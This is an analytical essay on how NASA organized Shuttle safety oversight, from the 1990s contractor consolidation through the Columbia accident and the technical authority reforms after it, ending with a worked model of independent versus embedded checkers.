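NASA uses "oversight" to mean having its own people check a contractor's work directly, and "insight" to mean monitoring the contractor through reviews, audits and metrics. Under the new contract, it planned to rely mainly on insight. It told GAO that it would keep oversight of "out-of-family" events, which might carry more risk than NASA already knew about and accepted. It would also return to oversight if the risk appeared to be rising.

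This plan depends on who classifies the event. Suppose a technician finds unusual wear on a valve. If the contractor's engineers decide that the wear is within past experience, they handle it themselves, and NASA may see it later only as an entry in a trend chart. If they classify it as out-of-family, meaning outside past experience, NASA decides what to do. A classification mistake can therefore keep NASA from reviewing a problem that needs its attention.

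The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel's *Annual Report* (1996) addressed the difficulty in February by recommending that NASA employees with direct experience of Shuttle operations help decide individual cases as well as write the definition. In November the Panel also asked that the contractor notify NASA of every change and anomaly and that NASA approve each classification. It wanted NASA to keep people on the work floor because audits and metrics were "not sufficient" by themselves.

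José Garcia, a senior engineer at the Kennedy Space Center, where NASA prepared and launched the Shuttle, had made a more basic objection. On August 25, 1995, he wrote to President Clinton that NASA was creating the "biggest threat to the safety of the crew since the Challenger disaster". Government and contractor engineering teams at Kennedy checked each other's work, and NASA wanted to end this arrangement to save money. Garcia admitted that it was expensive, but he considered it the most important reason the Shuttle had been more successful than other launch vehicles.

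Garcia and Kraft disagreed about what the second team contributed. Its engineers resembled Deming's two people making the same calculation separately if they examined the hardware for themselves, but were more like his five inspectors if they signed because the contractor had already signed. A count of the errors that one team found after the other missed them would have helped settle the question, but Kraft's team gave no such count, and there is none in the passages of Garcia's letter that the Columbia board quotes. As a government engineer, Garcia had an interest in keeping government engineers employed, although he wrote that only people with a hidden agenda or a fear of losing their jobs would disagree with him.

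NASA still awarded the contract three months after Garcia's letter. In 1996, the White House asked for a safety review of the restructuring, and Goldin assigned it to the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel in June. It is unclear whether the letter had anything to do with the review.

### How many people left

The workforce figures that the Columbia board obtained from NASA cover everyone who worked on the Shuttle, so they do not show how many safety staff left.

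| Shuttle workforce | 1993 | 1998 | 2002 | Change, 1993–2002 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 30,091 | 18,654 | 17,462 | −42% |
| Contractors | 26,310 | 16,700 | 15,744 | −40% |
| NASA employees | 3,781 | 1,954 | 1,718 | −55% |
| NASA employees at Kennedy | 1,373 | 691 | 615 | −55% |
| NASA employees at Johnson | 1,330 | 841 | 738 | −45% |
| NASA employees at Marshall | 874 | 379 | 337 | −61% |
| NASA employees at headquarters | 120 | 16 | 12 | −90% |

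The Shuttle program lost a larger share of its NASA employees than of its contractor employees. It had about seven contractor employees for each NASA employee in 1993 and about nine in 2002. Most of the staff reduction had happened by 1998.

The cuts that followed the workforce review removed about 23% of the Shuttle workforce. The board's report describes the 5,900 people cut as just under 13%, but its own table shows that 25,346 people worked on the Shuttle in 1995. By 1997 the total had fallen by 5,870. The workload also shrank, as flights dropped from eight in fiscal year 1997 to four in 1998.

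NASA had reduced its staff mainly through retirements, normal departures and buyouts, and a hiring freeze stopped it from replacing most of them for much of the decade. This avoided compulsory layoffs but gave managers little control over which skills they lost. Roy Bridges, director of the Kennedy Space Center, thought the cuts had gone too deep and threatened to resign unless NASA reversed them, especially among staff involved with safety. By early 2000 NASA's leaders had reached a similar conclusion and announced that the human spaceflight centers would hire several hundred people.

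### Evidence that the changes were safe

Kraft's team could have made a stronger case with evidence that GAO was collecting at about the same time. For its March 1996 report, GAO surveyed 39 NASA Shuttle managers and safety officials. About 90% said that the culture encouraged employees, to a great or very great extent, to discuss safety concerns. Just over 75% said that it put safety ahead of schedule to the same extent, and just over 60% said that it put safety ahead of cost. GAO also found that 76% said NASA should reduce quality assurance inspections and reviews. Many of the people who ran or depended on these checks evidently agreed with Kraft that there were too many.

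Besides hearing from managers, GAO staff watched the reviews before one launch and saw open debate and searching questions. They also compared how NASA handled two problems with joints in the Shuttle's solid rocket motors. Before Challenger, a manager had waived a launch restriction for six flights in a row without telling his superiors, though the rules required him to. In 1995, after hot gas slightly singed a seal on two flights, NASA informed all the program's managers and the public, and stopped launching until it understood the fault.

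These findings are encouraging, but GAO finished its work in December 1995, before program management moved to Johnson and before United Space Alliance took over. The managers were describing the system that Goldin was about to change, so their good opinion of it could equally be a reason to leave it alone. Some told GAO they were worried about further cuts and the move to a single contractor. Of nine who reported that NASA had saved money by delaying safety improvements, six said the delays had somewhat degraded the quality of safety information.

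By then the Panel had become less hostile to the restructuring. In its February 1996 annual report, it saw "no inherent reason" why a reasonable new structure could not be safe, provided NASA moved gradually and kept the checks and balances between its own experts and the contractor's. It found lower morale at Kennedy but no loss of commitment to safety. It warned that nobody could say at exactly what point further cuts would make the program unsafe.

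In November 1996 the Panel delivered the review the White House had requested and concluded that the efforts to streamline the program "have not inadvertently created unacceptable flight or ground risks". This is the best evidence in Goldin's favor, because the Panel was independent of the Shuttle program and had severely criticized the plan the year before. But the Panel reported only seven weeks after NASA signed the contract, so it was mostly judging plans and the people who would carry them out.

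The finding also came with 22 recommendations. The Panel wanted NASA to keep its existing safety processes for critical operations until the contractor had proved itself, and to reduce the amount of work before the number of workers. It supported NASA's policy that anyone involved could stop a launch, but worried that contractor employees would have fewer chances to take a problem to a NASA colleague when they did not want to raise it with their own boss. The arrangement worked for the moment because the managers on both sides had known and trusted each other for years. The Panel expected it to be tested after those people had left.

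## What investigators found after the loss of Columbia, 1999 to 2003

The restructured Shuttle program flew for almost three years before its first serious scare. In July 1999, five seconds after Columbia lifted off, a short circuit knocked out one controller on each of two main engines. A damaged wire had sparked against the rough head of a screw. During the same ascent, a metal pin came loose inside an engine and broke three cooling tubes in the nozzle. Fuel leaked out, and the engines shut down 0.15 seconds early. Backup systems compensated for both faults, and the crew completed the mission.

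NASA's head of space flight asked Harry McDonald, director of the agency's Ames Research Center, to review the Shuttle's systems and maintenance. McDonald's team of NASA, industry, academic and military experts worked from October to December 1999 and published its findings as NASA's *Space Shuttle Independent Assessment Team* (2000). The team concentrated on the orbiter, the winged vehicle that carries the crew. It examined wiring, engines, hydraulics, structure and software, as well as how the program managed risk and what its safety staff did.

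### The 1999 review

The safety staff never briefed McDonald's team directly and gave it little information, whereas the quality inspectors were easy to reach and told it a good deal. The team called the safety staff's degree of independence "difficult to assess". On paper, the staff were outside the Shuttle program and reported to the director of the Johnson Space Center, but they also had an indirect line to the program's manager. A separate assessment group at Johnson reported to the headquarters safety office.

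The Columbia Accident Investigation Board later wrote that McDonald's team had concluded that NASA's safety organization "was not sufficiently independent". The team's own finding was weaker, though the team did tell NASA that safety staff should again be an "independent oversight body" and not merely a "safety auditor".

McDonald's team described quality inspectors as a second set of eyes on the technicians' work and safety staff as a third, and thought that reducing both made one person's mistake more likely to go unnoticed. The team acknowledged that NASA had mostly eliminated government inspections where another inspection or test already existed. It still considered the eliminated inspections "a layer of defense", though Kraft's team would have called them duplicates.

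Some of the remaining checks were also worthless, because people had stamped inspection documents for the orbiter Discovery without inspecting the hardware. This is the problem Deming described with his five signatures, and hiring more inspectors would not necessarily solve it. McDonald's team wondered whether there were too few inspectors and whether the schedule had become more important than quality. It also suspected that NASA was recording fewer problems partly because it had fewer people looking for them.

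The loose engine pin shows what safety staff might have contributed. Pins had come loose 19 times before without rupturing a nozzle, and the program had come to treat pinning as a standard repair. McDonald's team thought this history should have raised the estimated probability to 1 in 10 and led to more checks, but nobody had updated the estimate. In 1995 the Marshall Space Flight Center had cut its safety support contractor from 150 people to 80 and stopped the statistical tracking of main engine problems.

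Cutting analysts may have contributed, but the team did not show that those analysts would have noticed the pattern. The team suspected that the wire damage was four or five years old, so the damage probably happened before United Space Alliance took over.

NASA strengthened quality assurance at the Kennedy Space Center before the team had finished its report. But in 2002 a task force supported by the RAND Corporation, a research organization, found that NASA still had no truly independent safety function with authority to halt a critical part of a mission. The task force suggested that such a function hold one of three "keys" needed to approve a launch.

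### The foam strike

Columbia launched on January 16, 2003. About 82 seconds later, a piece of insulating foam broke off the external fuel tank and hit the left wing, damaging the heat-resistant panels along its front edge. When Columbia re-entered the atmosphere on February 1, hot gas got into the wing and the orbiter broke apart, killing all seven astronauts.

Foam had been hitting orbiters for more than 20 years, and managers had come to see it as a maintenance problem. In October 2002, foam from the same part of the tank had struck a booster on another mission. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Why The Accident Occurred* (2003), the program then, for the first time, did not classify the loss of foam from that area as an in-flight anomaly. Managers ordered further work on the problem but set the deadline for after the next launch. At the readiness review for that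 launch, they accepted that the foam was "not a safety-of-flight issue".

### Who employed and paid the safety staff

Under NASA policy, headquarters decided what safety work had to be done, while program and project managers were responsible for safety and organized the work as they saw fit. The headquarters safety office signed the certificate that a Shuttle was ready to fly, but its head lacked the direct authority over safety throughout NASA that the Rogers Commission had recommended in 1986. Bryan O'Connor, who had resigned over the restructuring, returned in 2002 to run that office, but his appointment did not by itself change how the Shuttle program organized its safety staff.

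The Shuttle program manager was responsible for the vehicle's overall safety and had a safety staff of one. He could also get help from Johnson's safety division, but the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that a program's budget affected how much safety it could "buy" from a center. The programs were paying the people who were supposed to check them, a problem GAO had warned about in 1990. The safety offices also struggled to predict what the programs would order and to have enough staff ready.

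Kennedy Space Center had gone furthest toward integration, breaking up its safety and mission assurance organization and assigning the parts to the directorate that prepared Shuttles for launch. The board thought this made the staff more dependent on the program and increased the risk that quality inspectors would become too "familiar" with the work they checked. Kennedy still had a separate safety and independent assessment office under its director. Johnson and Marshall kept centralized safety organizations but also relied on program money to run them.

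At Johnson, one official held four roles across the center, the Shuttle program and headquarters. He was chief of the center's Shuttle safety division and the program's manager for safety, reliability and quality assurance. He also organized the safety review before each launch on behalf of headquarters. The board pointed out that this required him to make "an independent assessment of his own activities". It called the position a "single point of failure", an engineering term for a part whose failure can bring down a whole system. NASA's inspector general had already warned in March 2001 that the official's job overlapped with another manager's.

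A person in this position may be honest and competent and still be a poor safeguard. If he overlooks a hazard while advising the program, he is likely to overlook it again at the review before launch, because he has the same information and assumptions. The organization chart shows several checks, but they depend on one person's judgment.

The safety staff also had little ability to do their own analysis, so in O'Connor's terms they were short of capability. The board wrote that the staff had to choose between "rubber-stamping" the program's work and arguing in meetings against people who almost always had more information. A safety officer with the right to object but no laboratory, analysts or test budget will often have little to base an objection on.

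### Hazards between the parts

In 2001 the Shuttle program stopped requiring hazard analysis of the vehicle as a whole. United Space Alliance was responsible for the analysis and had delegated it to Boeing, which now had to analyze only the subsystems. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that no person or office in program management was responsible for a combined assessment of risk above the subsystem level.

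Such an arrangement handles hazards like the foam strike badly. The foam came from the tank, which Marshall managed, but it damaged the orbiter, which had its own office at Johnson. An engineer can show that a tank works properly after losing a little insulation without considering what the insulation might hit. Responsibility for foam loss sometimes lay with the tank office and sometimes with the orbiter office. The program also had an integration office to connect the work of the different offices, but it did not cover the orbiter and had no continuous responsibility for the foam.

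The Shuttle program had several safety offices but still developed the same weakness at its interfaces as the early missile program. A dedicated safety organization is therefore not enough, and someone must also be responsible for assessing the whole system.

The blind spot predated the 2001 decision, however. The board found little or no progress over two decades toward detailed, independent analysis of risk to the whole vehicle. The program also had a hazard report on debris strikes, but the board judged it useless for making decisions, and nobody had challenged it at the readiness review after the October strike.

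More paperwork would probably not have helped. The program was already tracking 5,396 hazards, of which 4,222 involved parts whose failure could destroy the orbiter and kill its crew. It had granted waivers for 3,233 of these, and more than 36% of the waivers had gone at least ten years without a review.

### The inspection cuts

After NASA handed much of its work to United Space Alliance, Kennedy reduced government inspections by more than 80%, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *A Look Ahead* (2003). The board gave more detailed figures for Marshall:

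| Inspections at Marshall | 1990 | 2002 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government | 49,000 | 13,700 | −72% |
| Contractor | 821,000 | 461,000 | −44% |

NASA flew six Shuttle missions in 1990 and five in 2002, so the lighter workload explains only a small part of the decline in inspections. Government employees did about 6% of these inspections in 1990 and about 3% in 2002. Marshall therefore had fewer inspections, and people outside the contractor's organization did a smaller share of them.

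These figures do not show how many useful inspections disappeared. At Kennedy, inspectors still checked nearly every task on the most critical equipment, as Deming's rule would suggest. The board also heard that some of the remaining required inspections were unnecessary, which supports part of Kraft's complaint. But people at Kennedy said the list omitted many critical items and was hard to expand. For two years before Columbia's last flight, staff asked for a final review of each main engine before it was sent for installation, but managers refused because they did not have enough people.

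The inspectors who remained had trouble rejecting bad work. Between October 2000 and March 2003, they recorded 20 formal rejections in the 141,127 inspections where they could have issued one, or about one in 7,000. The board considered this rate implausibly low, and technicians and inspectors agreed. Kennedy's quality managers told inspectors to help the contractor fix a problem instead of issuing a rejection. Some witnesses said managers had played inspectors against each other until one accepted work that another had refused.

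When inspectors at Kennedy helped the contractor fix a fault instead of formally rejecting the work, they left no record of the fault, so managers could not see which errors were becoming common or work out the defect rate that Deming's rule depends on. This kind of help resembles O'Connor's "yes, if", and it can be quicker and less hostile than a formal rejection. Inspectors can provide it and still record what they found.

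Some faults did get through. The board found documents showing that parts stamped "ground test only" had flown on the Shuttle.

### Safety staff during Columbia's flight

Engineers noticed the foam strike on launch films the day after liftoff, but none of the cameras had a clear view of the impact. Bob Page, who led the group studying the films, asked Wayne Hale, a Shuttle program manager at Kennedy, to obtain pictures of the wing in orbit. Hale knew how to request them from the military and agreed to look into it. Page's request was the first of three, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, which also counted at least eight missed opportunities to discover the damage.

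By that afternoon, before anyone had started to analyze the damage, managers had said the strike posed no safety problem and work on it could wait until after the holiday weekend. Boeing engineers worked through the weekend anyway. They used a computer model called Crater, which engineers had tested on debris no larger than 3 cubic inches. The foam was about 1,200 cubic inches, or 400 times as large. The engineer who ran the model had used it only twice before and had doubts about it, but he did not consult the more experienced team in California that had done such work before.

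The Crater model predicted that the foam would penetrate deeper than the thickness of the orbiter's heat-resistant tiles. The engineers discounted this result because the model usually overestimated damage from small objects and did not account for the tiles' stronger lower layer. Both points were reasonable, but nobody knew whether they held for an object 400 times as large. A safety engineer could have asked about this without being an expert on foam. The board found that safety staff provided no additional oversight of the analysis.

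Safety staff had the opportunity to speak up. A safety representative from a NASA contractor attended the January 20 meeting of the engineers assessing the damage. The engineers left that meeting wanting images of the wing. Safety staff also served in the Mission Evaluation Room, which provided engineering support, and on the Mission Management Team, which made the decisions. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board wrote that safety personnel in all three groups were "largely silent" during the events before the accident.

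Program managers refused the request for images, so the engineers had to show that the orbiter was in danger without the pictures that could have shown it. The board argued that managers should instead have required proof that the orbiter was safe, and imagined one saying, "Prove to me that Columbia has not been harmed." Anyone could have said this, but it is a safety representative's job to make such demands.

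The managers also had the launch schedule to worry about. Linda Ham, who chaired the Mission Management Team, was also responsible for preparing the next launch. NASA was under heavy pressure to deliver a Space Station module by February 2004, and it had used up all the spare time in its schedule. Most of Ham's questions about the foam were about how it would affect the next flight. In an email to the program manager, she called the earlier justification for flying after foam loss "lousy". They had both attended the review that accepted that justification, and neither had questioned it.

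Critics of integration worry about this conflict. The next launch was part of Ham's job, so she could pay more attention to it without being careless. Her team met only five times during the 16-day mission, although the rules called for daily meetings. Engineers briefed the Mission Evaluation Room on the damage for 40 minutes, but Ham's team later spent only three minutes on it.

### The right to stop

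When the investigation began, NASA officials told the Columbia Accident Investigation Board that any employee could stop an operation at the first sign of a problem. The board concluded that this did not reflect reality.

NASA's claim was partly true. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that workshops had strong programs for preventing injuries. United Space Alliance gave its workers cards stating their right to call a "time out", and it rewarded people who reported hazards. The plant that built the external tanks had a similar scheme called "This is Stupid". One employee told investigators, "If anything, we go overboard on safety."

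A technician can use this right when he sees a crane swinging toward a colleague. But stop authority is of little use when the danger comes from doing nothing, as it did for the engineers worried about the wing. Columbia was already in orbit, so they had no operation on the ground to halt. They needed someone to order photographs, and that required the approval of managers who did not think photographs were necessary.

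Rank also made it harder for engineers to raise concerns. Rodney Rocha, NASA's chief engineer for the heat shield, emailed a manager to ask whether the astronauts would inspect the wing, but never got an answer. He and other worried engineers discussed the problem with colleagues but did not take it directly to the Mission Management Team. Some engineers ran simulated landings with a blown tire "after hours", which the Columbia Accident Investigation Board took as a sign of reluctance to raise the matter officially. A safety organization with its own route to senior management could have given them another way to raise it.

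### How much the reorganization explains

The inspection cuts did not cause the accident. The board found major problems in quality assurance that it said were unrelated to the loss of Columbia but might contribute to a future accident. Managers knew about the foam strike within a day, so the decisive failure during the flight was in how they judged it.

Dividing the work between NASA and its contractor also caused fewer problems at first than critics had feared. United Space Alliance initially classified the strike as out-of-family, and NASA engineers joined the analysis, as the rules required. But managers did not give the group the formal status that would have put it under the program's procedures, so the engineers had no clear place in the chain of decisions.

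A single loss is too little evidence to show that the restructuring made the Shuttle more dangerous. NASA flew 54 missions without losing an orbiter between its return to flight in 1988 and the start of the contract in 1996. It then flew 34 more, through Columbia's last mission, and lost one. If the risk had been the same on all 88 flights, a single loss would have had a 34/88 chance, or about 39%, of falling among the last 34.

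The case against the restructuring therefore depends on how decisions were made, and the evidence on that is mixed. Kennedy moved safety staff into Shuttle processing, which was the clearest example of integration, but the important decisions during the flight took place mainly in the program run from Johnson. Johnson had a centralized safety organization with its own director. Moving its staff to another building would not have helped much, because its weakness was that it depended on the program for money and information and had given one person several conflicting roles.

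The board did not establish exactly why the safety representatives stayed quiet. Its chapter on organizational causes gives no example of a representative who held back to protect a budget or a career. Some may have accepted the engineers' analysis because they could not produce their own. The board blamed the safety organization's lack of "capability and resources" independent of the program. It argued that in a strong safety culture, safety experts would have had the authority to test whether the wing's panels could survive a foam strike. The board ran such a test after the accident, and the foam broke a large hole in a panel.

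This makes Columbia good evidence that a safety organization can have staff at the right meetings without providing an independent check. It is much weaker evidence about what happens without safety staff, because NASA still had safety offices at headquarters and at its centers. The board judged safety practice on the shop floor effective, so abolishing those offices could have damaged work that was going well, such as preventing injuries, even if it made little difference to the decisions about the foam.

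The engineers who pressed for images in January 2003 were not safety staff. They took responsibility for safety as part of their ordinary work, while the people with safety in their job titles contributed little. A supporter of the strong claim could fairly say this suggests that technical knowledge and a sense of responsibility can matter more than a title. But the engineers got no images, because the decision belonged to managers who were also trying to keep the next launch on schedule.

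## Independent technical authority after 2003 and what a second check adds

Before the Columbia accident, the Shuttle program controlled its schedule and budget, owned the technical requirements and could waive them. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that a program with all these powers could not check itself effectively, and recommended taking several of them away.

The board wanted an independent technical authority for the Shuttle, funded directly by headquarters and with no responsibility for cost or schedule. The authority would write the technical standards, and only it could waive them. It would also analyze hazards across the whole vehicle, verify that each Shuttle was ready to launch, and decide which events counted as anomalies. In October 2002, program managers had made that last decision about the foam themselves.

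The board also recommended giving the headquarters safety office its own funding and direct authority over the Shuttle's safety staff. It thought an independent safety function should be able to halt preparations for a flight and to intervene after launch if something went wrong, which is when Columbia's engineers would have needed its help.

### The Navy and the Aerospace Corporation

The board drew on three organizations that had managed dangerous technology for decades with few accidents. One was SUBSAFE, which the Navy started two months after the submarine USS Thresher sank in 1963. It is meant to prevent flooding and help a submarine recover from it. The Navy restricted how deep a submarine could dive and how it could maneuver until the vessel was recertified.

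A program manager who wants an exception to a SUBSAFE requirement needs approval from two other organizations, one that has the final say on technical requirements and one that verifies compliance. The board found that the Navy granted few waivers and that budget pressure had relatively little effect on the program. According to SpaceRef's summary of the October 2003 House hearing, the Navy had not lost a SUBSAFE-certified submarine to a safety or maintenance problem since the program began. Rear Admiral Paul Sullivan told the hearing that complacency was one of his biggest challenges and that all his employees attended an annual training session about the Thresher.

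Naval Reactors, a joint organization of the Navy and the Department of Energy, is responsible for the Navy's nuclear propulsion from research to disposal. Its engineers own the technical requirements, and safety is part of their job. The fleet runs the ships from day to day, but only within limits set by an independent division of Naval Reactors, and a fleet commander cannot relax a reactor limit to meet a deadline. Safety is therefore part of engineering but separate from the people who need the ship at sea, so advocates of either integration or independence can cite Naval Reactors.

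Admiral Frank Bowman, the director of Naval Reactors, told the hearing that he was the program's chief safety officer and heard about every safety issue as it happened. His organization also has some unusual safeguards. Its director serves for at least eight years, so he is likely to still be there when a shortcut goes wrong. It records the reason for every technical requirement, which makes it harder to drop a rule because nobody remembers its purpose. Key headquarters staff rotate through field posts, so they are less likely to lose touch with operations. If nobody disagrees with a proposal, managers have to examine it critically themselves.

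By 2003 the nuclear Navy had accumulated more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. If the accident risk was constant, it was below about 1 in 1,800 per reactor-year, with 95% confidence. The record does not show how much the organization's structure contributed, and the board gave much of the credit to the reactors' design and training.

The third model was the Aerospace Corporation, a federally funded research center that checks launches for the US Air Force. Its staff begin with a rocket's design requirements, follow the hardware and software through to the countdown, and study the flight afterwards. Before the launch, they send the Air Force a letter stating that they have independently verified that the vehicle is ready.

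The corporation had about 2,200 technical staff, with their own laboratories and analysis tools. They could repeat a contractor's calculation, while NASA's safety staff could usually only question it in a meeting. Ray Johnson, its vice president for space launch operations, said at the hearing that the corporation was completely separate from the programs it oversaw but worked closely with the Air Force and shared its goals.

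### The failure rates

The board wrote that the Aerospace Corporation's work had significantly reduced engineering errors. The board reported that the expendable rockets the corporation checked for the Air Force had a failure rate of 2.9%, compared with 14.6% in the commercial sector. If checking explained the whole difference, it would have prevented about four out of five launch failures (1 − 2.9/14.6 ≈ 0.80).

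Nobody assigned rockets to the two groups at random, so this was not a controlled comparison. The Air Force and commercial customers may have used different rockets and spent different amounts on testing. New rockets also tend to fail more often than established ones, so a group with more first flights would look worse regardless of who checked its rockets.

The board gives neither the number of launches nor the years they cover. If each group had 35 launches, one failure in the Air Force group and five in the other would produce rates close to those reported. With those numbers, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in the Air Force's favor about 10% of the time if the true risk were the same in both groups. The figures also came from a briefing at an Aerospace Corporation forum in September 2002, and the corporation had an interest in showing the value of its work. A count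 of the serious faults that its engineers caught and the contractors missed would be better evidence.

### What NASA built

NASA had already founded the NASA Engineering and Safety Center after the accident, to provide technical analysis from outside the programs. In *What System Safety Engineering Can Learn from the Columbia Accident*, Leveson and Cutcher-Gershenfeld objected that the center had no procedure for reviewing the safety of every program. They were also surprised that it did not include system safety engineering, the discipline that analyzes hazards arising from the system as a whole.

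Sherwood Boehlert, the chairman of the House Science Committee, said at the 2003 hearing that NASA's first ideas for reorganizing fell "significantly short of the mark". Admiral Harold Gehman, who had led the Columbia investigation, wanted a permanent process for raising safety problems. He expected cost and schedule pressures to return within 18 months and did not want to depend on senior managers to correct a bad decision.

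In early 2005 NASA set up an independent technical authority under its chief engineer. He appointed senior engineers, called technical warrant holders, who each owned the requirements for a system or discipline and decided on exceptions to them. At about the same time, Leveson, Barrett and colleagues (2005), in *Modeling, Analyzing, and Engineering NASA's Safety Culture*, tried to map who controlled what in the Shuttle program, but decided that the structure was "too much of a mess" to produce a useful model. They finished their first phase in February 2005, too soon to judge the new authority.

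In 2006, under a new Administrator, Michael Griffin, NASA replaced the warrant holders with technical authorities for engineering, safety and health, and delegated much of their work through the directors of its field centers. An engineer who disagreed with a program manager could appeal through a separate chain of command, and the two chains met near the top of the agency. O'Connor described this arrangement for waivers in 2009.

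The new design put the authority closer to the engineers who knew the hardware. It also made the authority depend more on the center directors, whose centers get much of their work from the programs. The board had wanted a clearer separation from the programs, with funding directly from headquarters.

### The safety panel's recent warnings

In its *Annual Report 2024* (2025), the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel called open retaliation against someone who raised a safety concern "exceedingly unlikely" at NASA and said it had heard of no such case. The panel was more worried about subtle norms that discourage people from speaking up. It also wanted NASA to keep control of safety-related development decisions as private companies took over more of human spaceflight.

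The panel was more worried about technical authority in its next report, released in February 2026. NASA's summary lists the subject among the agency's biggest challenges. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NASA's 2025 safety report flags ISS aging systems, Artemis risk* (2026) gives the panel's four principles for technical authority: independence from cost and schedule pressure, the same standards across programs, adequate resources, and lasting support from leaders. The panel thought staff losses, changes of leadership and uncertain budgets threatened effective oversight. It also criticized NASA for using fixed-price contracts too early in the development of crewed spacecraft, which blurred responsibilities and left the agency less able to oversee the companies' technical work.

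NASA lost about 4,000 civil servants in 2025, nearly 22% of the total, according to GAO. SpaceQ's *NASA faces structural and budgetary challenges in low Earth orbit* reports that budget cuts will leave the agency with its smallest staff since 1960. After such cuts, a technical authority can keep all its formal powers but lose the people who know when to use them, which in O'Connor's formula reduces its capability without changing its authority.

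Staffing was already a problem for the independent boards that review NASA's programs and projects at major stages of development. In a survey by NASA's inspector general, nearly half of the respondents said that some roles on these boards were especially hard to fill (NASA OIG, 2025). One reason was a preference for civil servants. The inspector general also found missing guidance and poorly kept records in the process for avoiding conflicts of interest, which matters because a reviewer from outside the project can still have a personal stake in it.

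NASA has also continued to have trouble deciding what counts as an anomaly. During a crewed test flight in 2024, Boeing's Starliner spacecraft partially lost control before reaching the Space Station, then regained it and docked without injuries. NASA (2026) gave the flight its most serious mishap classification because of what could have happened. Less than a week after NASA presented its findings, the panel's report recommended that NASA require timely declarations of mishaps and highly visible close calls.

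The panel can advise NASA but cannot require it to change a mission. In October 2026 it said it would recommend re-examining Artemis IV, NASA's planned return to the lunar surface, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Safety Panel Concerned About Artemis IV, Future Access to LEO* (2026). Before astronauts use the lander, NASA requires an uncrewed test in which it touches down and restarts its engine, but does not require it to take off and return to orbit. Jared Isaacman, NASA's Administrator, wants the Artemis IV landing before January 2029. The panel had also wanted Artemis III re-examined, and it welcomed Isaacman's decision to change that mission from a landing to a docking test in Earth orbit.

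### Inside engineering, outside project management

Leveson and Cutcher-Gershenfeld argue that safety engineers need independence from project management but not from engineering. They also need influence on decisions and direct contact with most of the organization. NASA had put its safety engineers in quality assurance offices, which had low prestige among engineers and were far from design decisions.

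The best reason to keep safety inside engineering is that designers can remove a hazard altogether. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues rank backups and protective devices among the least effective and most expensive ways to make a system safe in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*. A safety engineer who sees the design only when it is finished can do little except ask for more backups and protective devices.

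But a safety group that works closely with a program can also lose its independence. In 1981 NASA set up the Senior Safety Review Panel to examine new Shuttle hazards and the reasons for considering old ones resolved. Its members and its chair came from the safety organizations. According to Leveson and Cutcher-Gershenfeld, the Shuttle program first asked to send advisers, who became members after a few years and eventually took leading roles. By 2000 the program office was responsible for the panel, its representatives outnumbered the safety engineers, and someone from the program office chaired it, in violation of a NASA rule. NASA dropped a proposal to take away the safety engineers' votes after it caused an uproar.

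Each of these steps probably looked like better cooperation. Program staff knew the hardware, and a panel without them would have been less well informed. NASA could have kept them as advisers and reserved the votes and the chair for safety staff.

Leveson and her colleagues also explain why such safeguards weaken after a period of success. When an organization cuts its safety work, an accident usually does not follow for some time. Managers conclude that the cuts did no harm and make more of them. The more accidents safety engineers prevent, the less necessary they seem. One remedy Leveson and her colleagues suggest is to have someone outside the organization enforce the standards, so that managers cannot gradually lower them under pressure.

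One example is Walkerton, Ontario, where contaminated water made 2,400 people ill and killed seven. The province had closed a government laboratory that tested water, and private laboratories took over the work. Nobody required them to report bacterial contamination to the relevant ministries. The tests continued, but the officials responsible for overseeing the water supply no longer received the information they needed.

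### When a second check makes people careless

Scott Sagan, a political scientist who studied near-accidents with American nuclear weapons, is more skeptical about adding checks. Backups make a system more complex, and the added complexity can cause new failures. In a 2004 article about guards at nuclear sites, he described three other ways that extra protection can backfire. The backup may fail for the same reason as the original. People may put in less effort because they expect someone else to catch their mistakes. And an organization that feels safer may take greater risks.

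The Challenger accident shows the first and third of these. Each joint in the Shuttle's booster rockets had two rubber seals, called O-rings. The failure of the first led to the failure of the second, so they were not independent. Leveson and colleagues add that the second seal had convinced managers that the Shuttle would survive a cold-weather launch even if the first one failed. The Columbia board also warned NASA that adding protective layers was not always the best choice.

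Sagan's evidence doesn't show how often this happens. As Leveson and her co-authors note, his long list of near-misses could mean either that the United States was lucky or that its safeguards worked. But he makes a better case against added checks than Kraft or Ball did. Whether a second check is worth having depends on how much it catches and how careless it makes people.

### A worked example

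Suppose a design contains 1,000 flaws and the builder misses 10% of them, leaving 100. A checker who misses 20% of flaws then examines the design. If their mistakes are unrelated, the checker misses 20 of the remaining 100.

Their mistakes will usually be related, because some flaws are hard for anyone to see, and people with the same training and data tend to overlook the same things. Let *p* be the fraction of flaws the builder misses and *q* the fraction the checker misses. Let *r* be the correlation between their misses, which is zero if they are unrelated and higher if they tend to miss the same flaws. The fraction that both miss is:

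*pq + r√(p(1 − p)q(1 − q))*

The first term is the overlap expected by chance, and the second is the effect of shared blind spots. With *p* = 0.1 and *q* = 0.2, the formula becomes 0.02 + 0.12*r*. If *r* is 0.5, the builder and checker miss the same 8% of the flaws, so 80 of the 1,000 remain. The checker still finds 800, but the builder has already found 780 of those.

Now suppose the checker works inside the builder's team, knows the design better, and misses only 10%. The fraction that both miss is then 0.01 + 0.09*r*. This is lower than the independent checker's 2% only if *r* is below about 0.11. Keeping *r* that low would be difficult for someone who attends the team's meetings and relies on its data.

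An independent checker may also share some of the builder's blind spots, perhaps because both trust the same test report. If the correlation between their misses is 0.1, 32 flaws remain, and the embedded checker leaves fewer as long as the correlation between her misses and the builder's is below about 0.24.

A second check also helps only if someone acts on its warnings. If managers act on only half of the independent checker's warnings, they fix 40 of the 80 flaws that he found and the builder missed. That leaves 60, or 6% of the original total. An embedded checker whose colleagues act on every warning would leave fewer flaws at any *r* below about 0.56.

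| Arrangement | Warnings that managers act on | Flaws remaining out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Builder alone | – | 100 |
| Independent checker, *r* = 0 | All | 20 |
| Independent checker, *r* = 0 | Half | 60 |
| Checker with the same 20% miss rate, *r* = 0.5 | All | 80 |
| Embedded checker, *r* = 0.1 | All | 19 |
| Embedded checker, *r* = 0.3 | All | 37 |

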